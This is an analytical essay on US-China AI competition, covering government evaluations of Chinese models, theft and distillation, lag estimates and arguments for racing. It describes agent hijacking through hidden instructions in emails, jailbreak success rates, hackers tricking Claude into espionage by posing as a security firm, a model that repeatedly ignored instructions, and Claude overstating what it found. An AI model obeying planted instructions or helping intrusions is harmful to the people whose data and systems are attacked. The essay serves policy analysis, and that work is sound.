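On September 30, 2025, CAISI, the US testing center whose name had included "safety" until that June, published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists the American models as OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some of them private.

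The largest capability gap was in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow these instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

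The jailbreak result is easier to interpret than the "twelve times" figure for agents because CAISI gives both jailbreak rates. "Twelve times" could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and a company deciding whether to let an agent read its email would want to know which.

CAISI's summary treats political content as a security matter, reporting that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Ticong (2025) gives the underlying rates in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Party talking points appeared in 5% of DeepSeek's answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. Such content matters to a newspaper or a school, but it has little to do with whether an agent will leak a password, and fixing one problem wouldn't help with the other.

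CAISI lists adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lags, but also presents the growth of DeepSeek's downloads, nearly 1,000% since January 2025, as a reason for concern. Almost any figure would have supported the warning, because CAISI treats low use as a weakness and rising use as a danger. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, since one person may download a model and never run it while another serves it to a million customers. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief on Chinese open models, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) urge policymakers to look closely at how people deploy them.

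Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" that showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." His claim about foreign AI was broader than the tests supported, because CAISI had tested models from one Chinese company and none from France, Britain or Canada.

#### What the critics got right

The angriest response came from Eric Hartford, who calls CAISI's evaluation a "political hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford has an interest in the matter because he is a developer who publishes models with their refusals removed. His best point is that the evaluation blurs the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and downloading the model to run privately, which does not. CAISI neither found nor claimed to find hidden code that sends data anywhere. Hartford is also right that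 CAISI looked for Chinese political bias but not American bias.

Hartford's argument is weaker when he tells readers to run DeepSeek offline and watch their network traffic to see that it is harmless. Agent hijacking doesn't depend on where the model runs. A private copy that can read and send email could still pass on a password because a malicious message contained instructions to do so. Hartford also complains that CAISI left out other open models, such as Llama and Mistral, but CAISI did test gpt-oss, an open American model. His objection to private benchmarks has some merit because outsiders can't check them. CAISI also has a good reason to use them, since a developer may have trained its model on the public ones.

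### The later tests

CAISI went on testing Chinese models, and its later results are harder to dismiss as propaganda because several of them favor the Chinese side.

In December 2025 CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model yet but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's. It agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English, so an American business would rarely encounter this bias. In its first month, it had a tenth of the downloads that DeepSeek's R1 had in the same period after release.

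In 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek more expensive than a comparable American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

The greatest change was in security. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu. In July 2026 CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on the model, and all of them failed. Against attacks designed for it, the model did worse than closed American models but better than other open models. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a jailbreak. However, it never refused on ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step. "Chinese models are easy to hijack" was a fair summary of DeepSeek's models in September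 2025, but by July 2026 it was no longer a safe generalization.

In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI measured the capability of the American models with their outer safeguards off, such as the classifiers that block dangerous requests, and measured their safety with those safeguards on. Both choices are sensible, because the first shows the most a model can do and the second shows what the public gets. But no single American product has both sets of scores. GLM-5.2, which CAISI ran on its own servers, had no such safeguards in either test. Part of the safety gap therefore comes from comparing a finished service with a model without outer safeguards, and an American open model might show some of it as well.

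#### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

On July 17, 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The article relied largely on rankings from Arena, which evaluates models partly by how well they build the visible part of websites. Six days later, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which gave a very different impression. In tests on 41 real browser flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, points out that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall on that benchmark, against an average of 76.2% for American models that the institutes did not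 name.

Both accounts could be accurate. A model can be excellent at building web pages and mediocre at exploiting browsers, and neither skill alone shows which country leads.

Kimi K3 also completed the 32-step simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview in April. Officials will hear that the Chinese model is far behind if they ask how well it performs, but they will hear that it can complete the attack if they ask only whether it is able to.

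GLM-5.3 followed in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers working with Anthropic, reports that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without help, as Mythos Preview could. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) counts 50 exploits in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, but CAISI had independently called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open model.

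The security firm Irregular found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions. This second finding is about control and would be just as worrying in an American model, but coverage of a Chinese model presents it as another danger from China.

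Nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after its release. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Blanco quotes, thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does weaken the case a little, but a month is a short time, and victims often can't tell which model an intruder used.

### The espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. This was the best-known public evidence for the claim that China will misuse AI.

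By Anthropic's account, people chose the targets and built a system that gave Claude small tasks, each of which looked innocent on its own. They told Claude it was working for a legitimate security company on a defensive test. Claude then scanned networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried passwords and sorted the stolen data. People stepped in at four to six decision points in each operation. Anthropic confirmed a small number of successful intrusions and estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

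Anthropic could see the conversations, so its description of how the hackers deceived Claude and what they asked for deserves considerable weight. It also reported facts that made the story less impressive, such as Claude claiming to have found passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret.

The attribution to China is harder to assess. Anthropic published no technical indicators, such as the addresses or files that defenders use to look for the same intruder, and it didn't explain how it connected the accounts to a government. Several security researchers complained about this. The company may have had good reasons, including protecting victims' privacy and keeping the hackers from learning what gave them away. But an outside analyst could report only that Anthropic attributed the campaign to China, and would need another source before treating the attribution as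 established.

The figure of 80% to 90% describes how much of the activity the AI carried out, not how much of the campaign's success was due to AI. Ordinary scanning software also performs most of the actions in its part of an attack. To learn what Claude added, an analyst would need to know how many organizations the same group could have broken into without it, and how many people that would have taken.

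Officials drew different lessons from the campaign. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, called for making AI regulation an immediate national priority. The Republican-led House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify the following month, and its members discussed the campaign mainly as a Chinese threat to American networks. Both readings are valid, but the regulation Murphy wanted would apply to Anthropic, while a response aimed at China might not change the company's safeguards. In March 2026, Gabbard used the data-extortion operation, not this campaign, as her example for the Senate.

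### Theft and copying

Stealing a model means obtaining its weights, while distilling one means training another model on its outputs. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Disputes arise when a company distills a competitor's model in violation of the terms of service.

*US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint warning in September 2026 that Chinese AI companies were distilling American frontier models. The House committees write that Chinese developers used networks of intermediaries and fraudulent accounts. The most specific public numbers had come from Anthropic, which in February accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million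 exchanges with Claude. MiniMax was responsible for about 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

Account records are good evidence that someone collected the outputs, but weaker evidence for the House committees' larger finding that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" depends on capabilities taken from American models. Showing that would require estimating how good the Chinese models would have been without the copied data, and the number of exchanges isn't enough to estimate this. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be a trivial share of the text used to train a large model, but DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that about 800,000 well-chosen examples from its own R1 could greatly improve much smaller models. A small amount of data can matter a lot at the end of training, or hardly at all if the developer already has similar data.

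Distillation also gives the copying company only a model that imitates some of the original's answers, possibly without its safeguards, and the company has to repeat the work when the original improves. Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model at once. An AI developer can limit distillation by checking who its customers are and watching for unusual patterns of use, but it protects weights by controlling access inside its own buildings and networks.

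The House Intelligence Committee took up spying on US AI labs in July 2026. Former officials told the committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Such witnesses can describe how foreign intelligence services work, but much of what they know is classified.

A criminal case provides firmer evidence, because the prosecution had to prove its account in open court against a defense. In January 2026 a jury in California convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while building ties with Chinese companies. But Ding took information about the machines that train models, not model weights.

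### How far behind is China?

Estimates of China's lag differ by a factor of four, mostly because they compare different things:

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with US models, on benchmarks DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | The same model, on nine benchmarks CAISI chose | About 8 months |
| Representative Jim Himes, 2026 | China with the United States in general | 6 months |
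| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open models with closed models, on hacking | 6–7 months |
| Sebastian Raschka, December 2026 | The best open model with the best public closed ones, overall | About 3 months |

CAISI explains its method most fully. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability $\theta$ for each model and a difficulty $\delta$ for each task from the pattern of successes. The chance that a model solves a task is then

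$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}.$$

On the scale CAISI uses to report ability, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high ($10^{460/400}$). On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI expressed the gap in months by finding an American model at the same level as DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

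DeepSeek's estimate of two months uses the same model and the same method of comparison by date as CAISI's estimate, but different tests. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that no developer could have trained on, so its estimate is the better guide to general ability. The two models scored within a few points of each other on high school mathematics because the questions had become too easy to separate them, and anyone who relies on such tests will conclude that China has caught up.

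Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, gives a memorable round number but doesn't specify a test. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for the research group Epoch AI, specifies the test but isn't strictly about China. It compares open models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep to themselves. The gap for open models is similar to the gap for Chinese models only because the leading open model, GLM-5.3, is Chinese. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, also measured open models, using general scores from the company Artificial Analysis. He put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best closed models on sale, and the best American open model, from Amazon, about six months behind them.

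None of these figures include models that laboratories have built but not released. If American companies hold back their strongest models for longer than Chinese companies do, the true gap is larger than the public one. Theft could also close the gap overnight. Britain's AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on hacking, down from six to ten. This lag matters to the institute because it is roughly how long defenders have to prepare after a closed model gains a dangerous ability, before the same ability appears in open models, whose published weights nobody can recall.

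The House committees' statement that the six-month lag "no longer holds" in cybersecurity reflects only a small change, from six months to five. They base it on GLM-5.3 matching an American model from five months before. September 2026 was different because the American frontier had passed a dangerous level in April, and a follower with a steady lag of either length was bound to pass it later in the year.

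### Does China ignore AI safety?

China already regulates generative AI, which makes it hard to defend the argument, often made by opponents of regulation, that American caution is pointless because China won't exercise any. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. No federal law in the United States requires anything similar before release.

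Those rules largely protect political control, though. They require AI output to uphold "core socialist values." CAISI counts it as a flaw when a model repeats a Party narrative, but Chinese law may count the same answer as safe. An American official who reads that China tests all its public chatbots for safety should ask what the tests contain.

Other Chinese documents address the dangers that concern safety researchers elsewhere. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later, warns that AI could help people develop biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It also describes AI systems that acquire resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from humans. The public US threat assessment of 2026 contains no description of loss of control as explicit as this. But the framework is only guidance, with no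 penalty for ignoring it.

China's closest equivalent to the British and American institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025. This network of universities, state research bodies and laboratories gives foreign researchers someone to talk to, but it isn't known for testing leading models before release, which is the British institute's main work.

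Chinese companies' conduct is a better test than official documents, and Zhipu's record is mixed. It signed the company safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. In August 2026 it announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at exploiting flaws that the company would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners examined the model during the delay. Zhipu then published the weights for anyone to use, and within weeks Fasano and colleagues were getting past the safeguards most of the time. It is fair to say that Zhipu recognized the danger but did much less about it than Anthropic had with Mythos Preview.

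American and Chinese officials also discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The subject came up between the governments again in 2026, and in September both were expressing concern about AI's dangers, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Expressing concern is easy, so an arrangement to warn each other when an AI system escapes control, or to compare testing methods, would be much stronger evidence that either side is serious. Either government could do these things without trusting the other's intentions.

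### What the comparison gains and costs

Framing AI safety findings around China wins attention from both parties. Himes, a Democrat, and the Republican chairs of the two House committees all worry about Chinese models. Anthropic's espionage report led to a congressional invitation within weeks. The advantage may be smaller than advocates assume, since state legislators in Schiff and Schiff's experiment responded to AI ethics as readily as to competition with China.

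The clearest practical benefit is better laboratory security. A warning about distillation gives companies a reason to check their customers, and a hearing about spies gives them a reason to protect their model weights. Both measures also hinder criminals. Laboratories that already know they should spend more on security may find it easier to justify the cost when three federal agencies have named an adversary.

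Framing a finding around China can also direct attention to the wrong feature of a model. GLM-5.3 is dangerous because it can build exploits and anyone can download it. An equally capable American model, released the same way, would be about as useful to a criminal. A rule against Chinese models in federal offices would protect those offices from hijacked agents, but criminals would still have GLM-5.3. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes the debate that followed Kimi K3, between alarmed security officials and technologists who liked the model's low price and open weights. Although the debate was nominally about China, both groups were often arguing about openness.

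National security framing can make cooperation with China harder even when the finding is sound. In September 2026 the Chinese site Huxiu published a translation of a report by the think tank CNAS on the national security risks of Chinese AI, under the title *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). The editor's introduction says that the "security threats" in such reports serve to lobby the US government to suppress China. The same article includes the report's estimate that China is 3 to 12 months behind, so a Chinese reader can easily conclude that Americans discover dangers in Chinese models as those models become competitive. Lutnick's introduction to the DeepSeek evaluation makes that suspicion reasonable. If CAISI later found a real loss-of-control problem in a Chinese model, it would need the developer to believe the finding, and a minister's boast about American dominance on the first page would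 make that harder.

The people most exposed to the suspicion are Chinese-born researchers in the United States, who make up a large share of the country's AI talent. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, aimed to prosecute economic espionage but also brought cases against academics over undisclosed ties, several of which collapsed. Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent near its end and published the results in 2023. They found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers, which suggests that a campaign against espionage can frighten many people who aren't spies. Frightened people may have been more likely to answer, and the survey covered universities rather than AI companies, so the figure may not reflect how staff at a frontier laboratory feel.

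Ding's conviction shows that insider theft is a real problem, and the details of the case suggest how a company might detect it. According to prosecutors, Ding copied material from Google's files into a notes application, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A system that flags large, unusual transfers could catch this no matter who did it. Screening by birthplace would put thousands of innocent employees under suspicion and miss an American-born employee who sold the same files.

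## Do safety warnings become arguments for racing?

A government warned that AI could threaten its country's survival also learns how powerful the technology might be, and that a rival could get it first. Some readers conclude that their country should race, meaning that it should develop AI faster and less cautiously to be ahead of a rival. Three American documents from 2024 and 2025 reached conclusions of this kind, though they treated the risk of losing control of AI very differently.

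### From a manuscript to a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, until the company fired him in 2024. That June he published "Situational Awareness", a book-length manuscript predicting AGI as soon as 2027. Kannegieter (2024) objects that the prediction's assumptions need more scrutiny.

*The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on China in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, contains both a safety warning and a call to win. In the 1991 Gulf War, a coalition with equipment 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because automated researchers would get through decades of military progress in that time. He also expects serious difficulty in controlling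 such systems, and warns that a close race would make both sides abandon caution. He therefore wants the United States to get well ahead and stop China from stealing its work.

Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report. The first recommendation in its technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), is for Congress to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to acquire AGI. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and a "DX" rating, which gives a defense program's orders priority over others.

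The commission's evidence for a race to AGI was thin. In its key findings, the commission says that the United States leads in AI models and computing power, and mentions Chinese efforts to build advanced models but no Chinese program to build AGI. In its recommendation, it defines AGI first as AI "as good as or better than" humans and then as AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task, so a program could meet the first definition without coming close to the second.

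The recommendation does not mention Aschenbrenner's worry about control. When Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) raised it, commissioner Michael Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government, and that there were "definitely risks along the way." Vice chair Randall Schriver was more concerned about complacency, and neither answer addressed the possibility of a system that no government controls.

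The public evidence shows that the recommendation followed the manuscript, but not that the manuscript led to it. Kuiken told Axios that he had proposed the idea to his colleagues, and his stated reason was that China might be further ahead than anyone knew. The chapter draws on a hearing held four months before the manuscript came out, although that hearing covered emerging technologies in general. People in Silicon Valley had also discussed a Manhattan Project for AI for years before Aschenbrenner wrote about it, though he probably made the idea more respectable in Washington.

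### Gladstone's second report

Gladstone AI's 2024 plan for the State Department proposed a licensing agency. Its April 2025 report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), tries to explain how a government-backed project to build superintelligence could succeed. The report draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, and cites both Aschenbrenner and the commission.

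| | 2024 plan | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Use safeguards to gain time for regulation | Gain time through a "substantial lead" over China, partly by disrupting Chinese projects |
| Regulation | A licensing agency, with civil and criminal liability | Stricter security rules for data centers, and oversight inside a national project |
| Treaties | Safeguards in international law and an agency to verify them | No deal that depends on trusting China, though chips that enforce a deal might allow one later |
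| Loss of control | A main reason for the government to intervene | A reason to seek a longer lead and pay for research on control |

In 2024, Harris and colleagues warned that countries competing for advanced AI could start "an AGI arms race" and make fatal accidents and war more likely. A year later, Harris and Harris wrote that "the race to superintelligence is already on."

The 2025 report, however, recommends that the United States push ahead only after delaying China's work and then securing its own laboratories, because China may soon obtain any advance made at a poorly guarded laboratory. It recommends that leaders be able to halt the project if control looks too difficult. It also calls for better intelligence on China's progress, partly so that the United States could safely choose not to build superintelligence at all.

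They were also still worried about control. They asked 12 current or former researchers at frontier laboratories about the chance of losing control of a superintelligence, and typical answers ranged from 10% to 80%. Even so, they call themselves optimistic that a national project could solve the problem well enough for its purposes, though the interviews don't seem to support that optimism.

The greatest reversal is on treaties. Harris and Harris write that "no national security professional we've spoken to" took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, and they point to Russia's treaty violations and China's growing nuclear arsenal. Both are good reasons to insist on verification. But the people they spoke to were not a random sample. Most respondents in IST's survey supported arms control for AI-enabled weapons, despite their doubts about international coordination.

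Washington had become much less interested in regulation by 2025, and the authors say they asked dozens of congressional offices which ideas were politically acceptable. The authors may have changed their minds, adapted their advice to the audience, or both.

#### "Almost certainly CCP-penetrated"

The summary of the 2025 report states that all US frontier laboratories "are almost certainly CCP-penetrated," meaning penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. The body of the report attributes this assessment to one unnamed former defense official with counterintelligence experience, but the summary presents it as the report's own finding.

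They do have other evidence. A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that together would have let someone take the company's most valuable model, and said managers left them unfixed for months. A former intelligence official said unpublished Google research had reached Chinese university students. Public cases include attempts to trick OpenAI employees into opening malicious emails, and the theft for which a jury later convicted the Google engineer Linwei Ding. This evidence makes it likely that China has obtained secrets from some American laboratories.

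It doesn't justify "almost certainly" for all of them. On the US intelligence scale, that phrase means at least 95%. If there were five laboratories and each had an independent 95% chance of being penetrated, the chance for all five would be

$$0.95^5 \approx 77\%,$$

which is only "likely." The cases are probably not independent, because the same agencies would be targeting every laboratory, so the true figure could be higher. But a reader also needs to know what "penetrated" means. One employee who passes on gossip and a thief who copies a model's weights would both count, and they would call for very different responses.

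Harris and Harris also recommend assuming that China knows every algorithmic secret the laboratories have. This is reasonable for someone designing a security system, who should prepare for the worst, but it would be a poor basis for estimating how far ahead the United States is.

### The argument for racing

The case for racing has roughly this form:

1. The first country to build superintelligence will have a decisive advantage over all others.
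2. Superintelligence is dangerous, whether a hostile government controls it or nobody does.
3. If we don't build it, a rival will.
4. Therefore, we must build it first.

Safety warnings directly support the second premise. They also lend support to the first, since an AI system that could overpower its makers sounds like one that could win a war. But the conclusion follows only if the rival would be a worse owner than we are, no agreement could stop both sides, and our hurry doesn't make the rival hurry too. We must also be able to control what we build, which the warnings give reason to doubt.

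The strongest version of the argument treats a lead as time to use for safety. Situational Awareness contrasts a two-month lead, which leaves no margin, with a two-year lead, which a country could "cash in" by pausing for six months at the most dangerous stage or by moving much of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it controllable. Aschenbrenner proposes offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win.

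This is a serious argument, because a developer with no close competitor can stop without being overtaken. But no two-year lead existed in 2026, when public estimates put China about two to eight months behind. A six-month pause would have used up most or all of that lead. The leading developer would also have to be willing to use its lead to pause. An American company two years ahead of China but two months ahead of an American competitor could pause for only about two months before the competitor caught up. The government could make all the companies pause together, but that would take strong regulation, which people who talk about a race often oppose.

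#### What a simple model shows

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team $i$ has a random capability $c_i$ between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s_i$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest $c_i - s_i$ builds the AI first. The winner's AI is safe with probability $s_i$, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

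A team scores 1 if it wins safely, $1-e$ if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where $e$ is enmity. When $e = 1$, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety level $s$, the follower can win only by choosing a level below $s - \Delta$. Doing so pays whenever $s - \Delta$ is more than $(1-e)s$, the follower's score for letting the leader win. The leader can prevent this by keeping $s$ at or below $\Delta/e$. In the safest equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing its own choice, the leader therefore chooses

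$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right).$$

With full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Increasing the lead to 0.6 lowers that chance to 40%, which supports Aschenbrenner's point about leads. Halving enmity to $e = 0.5$ also helps, lowering the chance of disaster from 80% to 60% when the lead is 0.2. Rhetoric that makes a rival's victory seem as bad as extinction would raise the chance of disaster, even if neither side's technology changed.

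Knowing more about capabilities can also raise the danger. Suppose two teams have full enmity and $\mu = 2$. If neither knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose full safety because each has a good chance of winning without reducing it, and there is no disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, the average chance of disaster is 33%. If they also know each other's, it rises to 42%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has to reduce safety to stay ahead.

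Better intelligence on China could therefore make a race more dangerous, although the effect depends on the parameter values. If $\mu = 1$ and $e = 0.5$, learning about the rival instead lowers the average risk from 56% to 42%, because a team that knows it is far ahead can be more careful.

The model leaves out much of what the policy debate is about. Each team chooses once and cannot negotiate, steal or sabotage. There is a single winner, every increase in safety slows a team down, and the teams know exactly how much each precaution reduces the risk. In practice, developers don't know how likely they are to lose control, and some precautions, such as better security, may protect a lead. The model shows how incentives can push careful people toward a disaster none of them want, but its percentages don't estimate the real chance of one.

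### Would winning be safe?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the racing argument's premises but argue that those premises make racing self-defeating. If superintelligence could disable China's nuclear weapons, China would have reason to attack American data centers before the United States finished building it. The United States could avoid that danger in only three ways. China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing. The American project might stay secret, but it would be too big to hide. Or China might expect to win, but then the American lead would be too small to allow time for safety.

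Their second point is that a country seeking a decisive advantage would need AI that improved too fast for anyone else to catch up, and that speed would leave the least time to develop ways of controlling it. Their third is that a few people in charge of such a system could overpower their own country's courts and elections, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

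Katzke and Futerman also explain why a government might race anyway. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if it holds back, with a result just as bad. Building then looks better. But holding back would look better if the chance of losing control were 30%, which is well within the range that Gladstone's interviewees gave, or if an agreement cut the chance of China building it from 20% to 5%.

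They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same. The payoffs to one country might be:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **We race** | 2 | 1 |

These are Katzke and Futerman's numbers, rearranged to match their description. Their printed table, if read in the usual order, swaps the 0 and the 2, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did.

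If $p$ is the chance that the rival holds back, we should hold back when $10p > 2p + (1-p)$, or when $p$ is more than 1/9, about 11%. But this threshold depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If that value were 9, $p$ would have to be more than 50%, and if it were 11, racing would always be better. Calling the situation a trust dilemma doesn't settle what the value should be, because someone who thinks an American victory would be safe and valuable will choose a high number, and someone who expects war or loss of control will choose a low one.

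Katzke and Futerman are less convincing on how countries would build the necessary trust. They think inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. In 2026 that looked doubtful, because the companies trying to build the most powerful systems were also training commercial products on the same kind of chips. Aschenbrenner also objects that a country that cheated could gain a decisive advantage within months, so neither side would dare rely on a treaty. Gladstone suggests chips that report or block forbidden work. These would help, but Harris and Harris expected them to take years to develop.

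Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium. Their argument addresses a common objection to restraint, that it requires governments to be altruistic.

### Does talk of a race create one?

In a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, the Cambridge University researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the story of a US-China AI race. He and the philosopher Stephen Cave had distinguished three dangers in a 2018 paper: the rhetoric of a race, an actual race, and someone winning it. Rhetoric can do harm by itself, because a government that believes it is in a race may have little patience for debate or cooperation, even if its rival isn't racing.

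A warning may also persuade the rival to start racing. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, points out that Chinese leaders can read American warnings too. If they believe that falling behind in AI would mean permanent subjugation, they have strong reason to speed up or to stop the leading country by force. Americans would then take China's reaction as proof that the warnings were right. The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly argues that "Situational Awareness" makes the dangerous world it describes more likely.

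Some of Gladstone's evidence fits this account. To show that China was already racing, Harris and Harris cite its one-trillion-yuan investment in AI (about $137 billion at market exchange rates). China announced the investment within days of the announcement of OpenAI's Stargate data center project. It might have been a response to Stargate, but a plan of that size could also have been in preparation for months, so the timing alone doesn't establish which country was reacting to the other.

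Werner allows that raising an alarm would make sense if China were fully committed to the race while Washington lagged behind. A claim that China is racing toward AGI therefore needs evidence about its programs and spending. Statements that it wants to lead in technology aren't enough.

#### Deregulation in the name of security

Talk of a race can also become an argument against domestic regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. In May 2025, for example, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without the ban, but it did not become law.

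Abiri identifies three promises behind such proposals and rejects all of them. The first is that deregulation will produce a lasting lead. Abiri answers that AI abilities spread too quickly for that, and notes that the measured performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. That may overstate the change, since scores also converge when a test becomes too easy. But even an eight-month lead is a small gain in exchange for permanently giving up oversight. A supporter of racing could reply that eight months might be decisive near superintelligence, but that would be a reason to drop rules at that point, not years earlier.

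The second promise is that regulation slows innovation. Abiri argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and says that environmental standards, for example, "created Tesla and BYD." That claim goes too far. One research review that Abiri cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. This finding is useful evidence against the claim that any regulation will lose the race, but it doesn't show that AI rules would speed up progress.

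The third promise is greater security. Abiri argues that without oversight, the same companies would be freer to release models that help with propaganda, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would rush to deploy systems they can't control. A rule requiring tests for such abilities protects the country even if a rival has no such rule, whereas a limit on model size could give an advantage to a rival that ignores it.

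### Deterrence by sabotage

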